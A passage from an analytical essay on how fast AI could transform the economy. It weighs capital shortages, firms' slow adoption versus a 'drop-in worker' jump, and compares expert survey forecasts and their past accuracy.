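A plumber has to diagnose a leak, plan the repair and carry it out. AI could do the diagnosis and planning through a headset, but a person or robot would still have to do the repair. Davidson's model leaves out physical labour and divides all work between cognitive tasks and physical capital, such as buildings and machines.

Even in that model, a shortage of capital comes to limit output tightly. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI workers without any additional capital would raise world output about sixfold. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* estimates about a fourfold increase, with technology also held fixed. Going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might then add very little output.

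A fourfold rise in output is two doublings, and a sixfold rise is more than two and a half. If output rose fourfold within two years, it would have to at least double in one of those years, and the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast under Christiano's test, even if growth then slowed while people built more factories. A shortage of capital therefore limits the size of a first surge in output but doesn't rule it out.

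The next stage depends on how quickly the economy can build capital. Jones and Tonetti assume that the capital stock is worth three years of output, that people invest a fifth of output and that 5% of the stock wears out each year. If output quadrupled and people still invested a fifth of it, the capital stock would grow by 22% in the first year and take a little over five years to double. Growth that fast would be extraordinary by historical standards, but people would have years to see it happening.

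Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build their model around this difference in speed. They treat intelligence and physical work as separate sectors because AI can grow as fast as computing does, while machines and human labour cannot. Restrepo instead assumes that computers can control whatever hardware a task requires, and he counts energy among computing resources. His model therefore has no physical bottleneck if robots become good enough and people can build enough of them.

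Robots that build more robots would loosen the limit further. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" and find that this typically speeds up growth. Davidson thinks his simulation makes physical capital grow unrealistically slowly because it leaves out AI's contribution to most kinds of technology. He expects that billions of AI workers could soon design robot factories that could double in number in a year. The world would still have to build the first factories with the machines and workers it already had.

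## Adoption delays and forecasts of many tasks automated together

People keep doing work that AI could do until firms assign it to AI. That delay could spread the effects of a sudden rise in AI's abilities over decades. It could also postpone the effects of a gradual rise until many firms adopt AI at nearly the same time.

### Why firms reorganise slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that there will be a long delay before AI's economic effects arrive. In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the path from research to economic effects into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products such as coding agents, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations restructure around the new tools. He expects the last stage to take decades and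 thinks it has barely started, even in software.

His main example is the electric factory. In a steam factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners at first only swapped the steam equipment for electric, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to get the full benefit, because they had to bring power to each machine, lay out the floor as an assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers.

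Unreliability also delays adoption. Suppose an agent gets 70% of a payroll company's accounts right. If it always succeeds with the same 70% of clients, the company can let it handle those clients, but if it has a 30% chance of failing with any client in any month, staff have to check every payroll. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these cases. The team tested models from three leading companies and found that accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, while reliability had improved by only five to ten percentage points.

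He therefore denies that any single capability milestone will unlock AI's economic value. He concedes that self-improving AI might break with past patterns, but points out that a new drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks slow integration could produce a jump. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, from his series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire who started five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. He expects developers to give models that background, let them work on one problem for the equivalent of months, and teach them to use a computer as a person does. The result would be a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that joins video calls, answers messages and completes projects that take a person weeks.

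Firms have to do a lot of tedious work to fit weaker models into their procedures, but he expects the drop-in worker to need very little. If developers build it before firms finish that work, the earlier models will never deliver most of their value. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect and writes that the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous", even if the models themselves improve smoothly.

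### One company under both arguments

Suppose the payroll company spends $10 million a year on wages. With today's AI tools it could save $3 million a year, after two years and $6 million of integration work. A drop-in worker would save it $8 million a year and make the tools obsolete. If the company expects the drop-in worker in D years, the tools pay for themselves only if

3 × (D − 2) > 6

so D has to be more than four years. If the company expects the drop-in worker sooner, it does better to wait. The table shows its yearly savings, ignoring one-off costs, if the drop-in worker arrives at the start of year 4:

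| What the company does | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then drops the AI in | $0 | $0 | $8m | $8m | $8m |
| Installs tools, then drops the AI in | $0 | $3m | $8m | $8m | $8m |
| Installs tools, then reorganises around the AI for ten years | $0 | $3m | $3.5m | $5.5m | $8m |

The first row shows Aschenbrenner's argument, which holds only if the drop-in worker arrives soon and is easy to install. If the company instead has to reorganise around the new AI, as in the last row, its savings rise slowly. The tools also stay useful for longer, so the company has less reason to wait for something better.

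Narayanan would also question the $8 million in savings. Coding agents mainly speed up the coding, which he estimates is perhaps a third of software work, and this fits the modest rise in software releases described earlier. Payroll tools similarly speed up the calculations, but staff still have to find out what each client needs and take responsibility for mistakes. An AI that can't do that work won't save $8 million, even if it is easy to install.

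The electric factory is only a partial guide to AI adoption. Unlike a motor, an AI that can read a company's manuals and use the same email and software as everyone else can adapt to the company as it is. Companies may therefore need far less than 40 years to reorganise around it. But the AI would still need to be reliable, and regulators would still have to allow it to do the work.

Firms' incentives are another reason to expect a late jump. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the whole wage if that task is the last one left, but still has to employ someone if the job has 19 other tasks that need a person. A reader of the essay commented that firms may therefore wait until the other 19 tasks can be automated cheaply, then replace the workers almost overnight. The payroll company would probably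 change less abruptly, because it could serve the same clients with fewer people once AI did half of the tasks.

As with the insurance claims described earlier, total output would surge only if output jumped at many companies at the same time. A single product available to all of them could cause that. But some companies would have to wait for regulators or for existing contracts to end, and AI companies would need enough chips to run AI workers for all of them.

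### What firms are doing now

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that the share of firms using AI recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in a little under five years. Narayanan expects slow adoption, but Aschenbrenner also expects it for models that take a lot of work to integrate, so the figure isn't evidence for one view over the other. A better test will be whether firms adopt AI systems faster when the systems can work more independently.

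In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This early evidence slightly favours Aschenbrenner, because agents are the closest existing thing to drop-in workers. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which favours Narayanan's view that firms benefit only after they change the work around the AI. That measure would not capture growing profits at firms that already reported some effect.

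The AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Customers clearly find today's models worth paying for, so not all of the value depends on a drop-in worker. This favours a fast but continuous takeoff in impact.

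Adoption has gone furthest inside the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, so research didn't necessarily go nearly seven times as fast. But these figures show that some organisations can change how they work in a year or two. Their staff know the technology unusually well, and they can test code automatically.

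*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with the public. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. The staff may be too optimistic about their employer's product, or the public may not know what the newest models can do. Both groups could also be right about their own jobs, in which case AI would reach human level at coding and research well before it did at most other work.

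### Every task or every occupation

Forecasting surveys ask more directly when AI will be able to do everything. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it asked about full automation in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about occupations, and when people could build machines to do any of them "better and more cheaply than human workers". The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance:

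| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap makes little sense if people take the questions literally. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Both questions also ask what machines could do, so slow adoption shouldn't affect the answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether the researchers surveyed in 2023 really expected people to have AI that was better at everything, including AI research, and then not use it for generations.

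Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest survey's researchers can't fully explain the gap either, but think the different definitions and wording may contribute. Respondents may think of computer work when they read "every task" but of surgeons and priests when they read "any occupation". Some may also have taken the occupation question to ask when employers would actually replace people. The 56-year gap is therefore poor evidence of how long adoption will take, or of how far apart in time AI will become able to do different tasks.

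The date that gets the most attention usually comes from the task question alone. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that its headline figure is biased because it leaves out the later occupation dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the task and occupation answers, and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

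AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

### Forecasts for separate tasks

In the surveys, researchers give different dates for different tasks. In 2016, they expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing a bestseller by 2049 and surgery by 2053.

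Those dates don't rule out a sudden crossing. Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance that AI masters every task in 2035 and a 60% chance that it masters essays in 2026 and surgery in 2060. Their median dates for essays and surgery would be 34 years apart, even though they gave a simultaneous crossing a 40% chance. To measure that belief, researchers would have to ask forecasters how long AI will take to master the last task after it masters the first.

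For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked respondents at three conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could automate. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. By these estimates, going from roughly a fifth of tasks to nearly all of them would take about half a century, compared with a few years in Davidson's simulations.

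### Coding first, or a longer wait

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, expects AI to automate coding and AI research first. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027, takes over AI research during that year and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. Programming reaches human level before most other work, but other fields follow quickly because AI is doing the research. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the time horizon on software tasks was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

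*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar order. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Separately, it says people should take seriously the possibility of fully automated AI research within the next few years. But it notes that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

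The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by that year. The definition of AGI is demanding, because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

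The panel's date is for the last of those occupations, so it doesn't show how close together the experts expect the others to cross the threshold. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. The two forecasts suggest the panel expects AI to be capable of advanced mathematics well before it can do all office work. Murphy and colleagues also report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

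| Forecast | What it dates | Assumed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Nearly all remote jobs by 2027 | Broad crossing at once |
| *AI 2027* | Programming, then AI research, then nearly everything, all in 2027 | Led by coding and research |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 | Led by coding and research |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, around 2050 if before 2100 | Probably staggered |
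| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068 | Staggered |

A separate survey by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities shows that forecasters can expect a limited effect on jobs even if AI gains broad abilities. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid progress" by 2030. In that scenario, AI does years of research in days, produces prize-winning writing and music, and acts as independently as a chief executive. Even then, the economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3%. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that the fastest scenarios could bring economic growth rates not seen since the Second World War.

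### How earlier forecasts have fared

Researchers have often underestimated how soon AI would make progress on work that is easy to check. In 2023, respondents to an AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. Some of the others may contain errors, and top journals haven't yet judged them, but the first forecast, which implied 2045, now looks much too late.

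Forecasters in a survey about 2025 made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, passing the median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Some forecasts have overestimated how quickly AI would replace whole occupations. Narayanan recalls that about a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted radiologists would be almost extinct within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown. Narayanan also says that AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

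Other forecasts are harder to score because people disagree about what counts as automation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents expected AI to be able to automate 40% of tasks by 2023, but that year Davidson thought it could readily automate less than 1%. The 2016 survey's forecast for truck driving may prove partly right, since Imas reports that Aurora and Kodiak already run driverless trucks on limited routes.

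Aschenbrenner's 2027 date hasn't passed. He was right that chatbots would develop into agents that use computers and work for hours, but the best published result on complete freelance projects is still 15.8%. He warned in 2024 that his margin of error was large, that a shortage of training data might stall progress, and that regulation could slow the use of AI in law and medicine.
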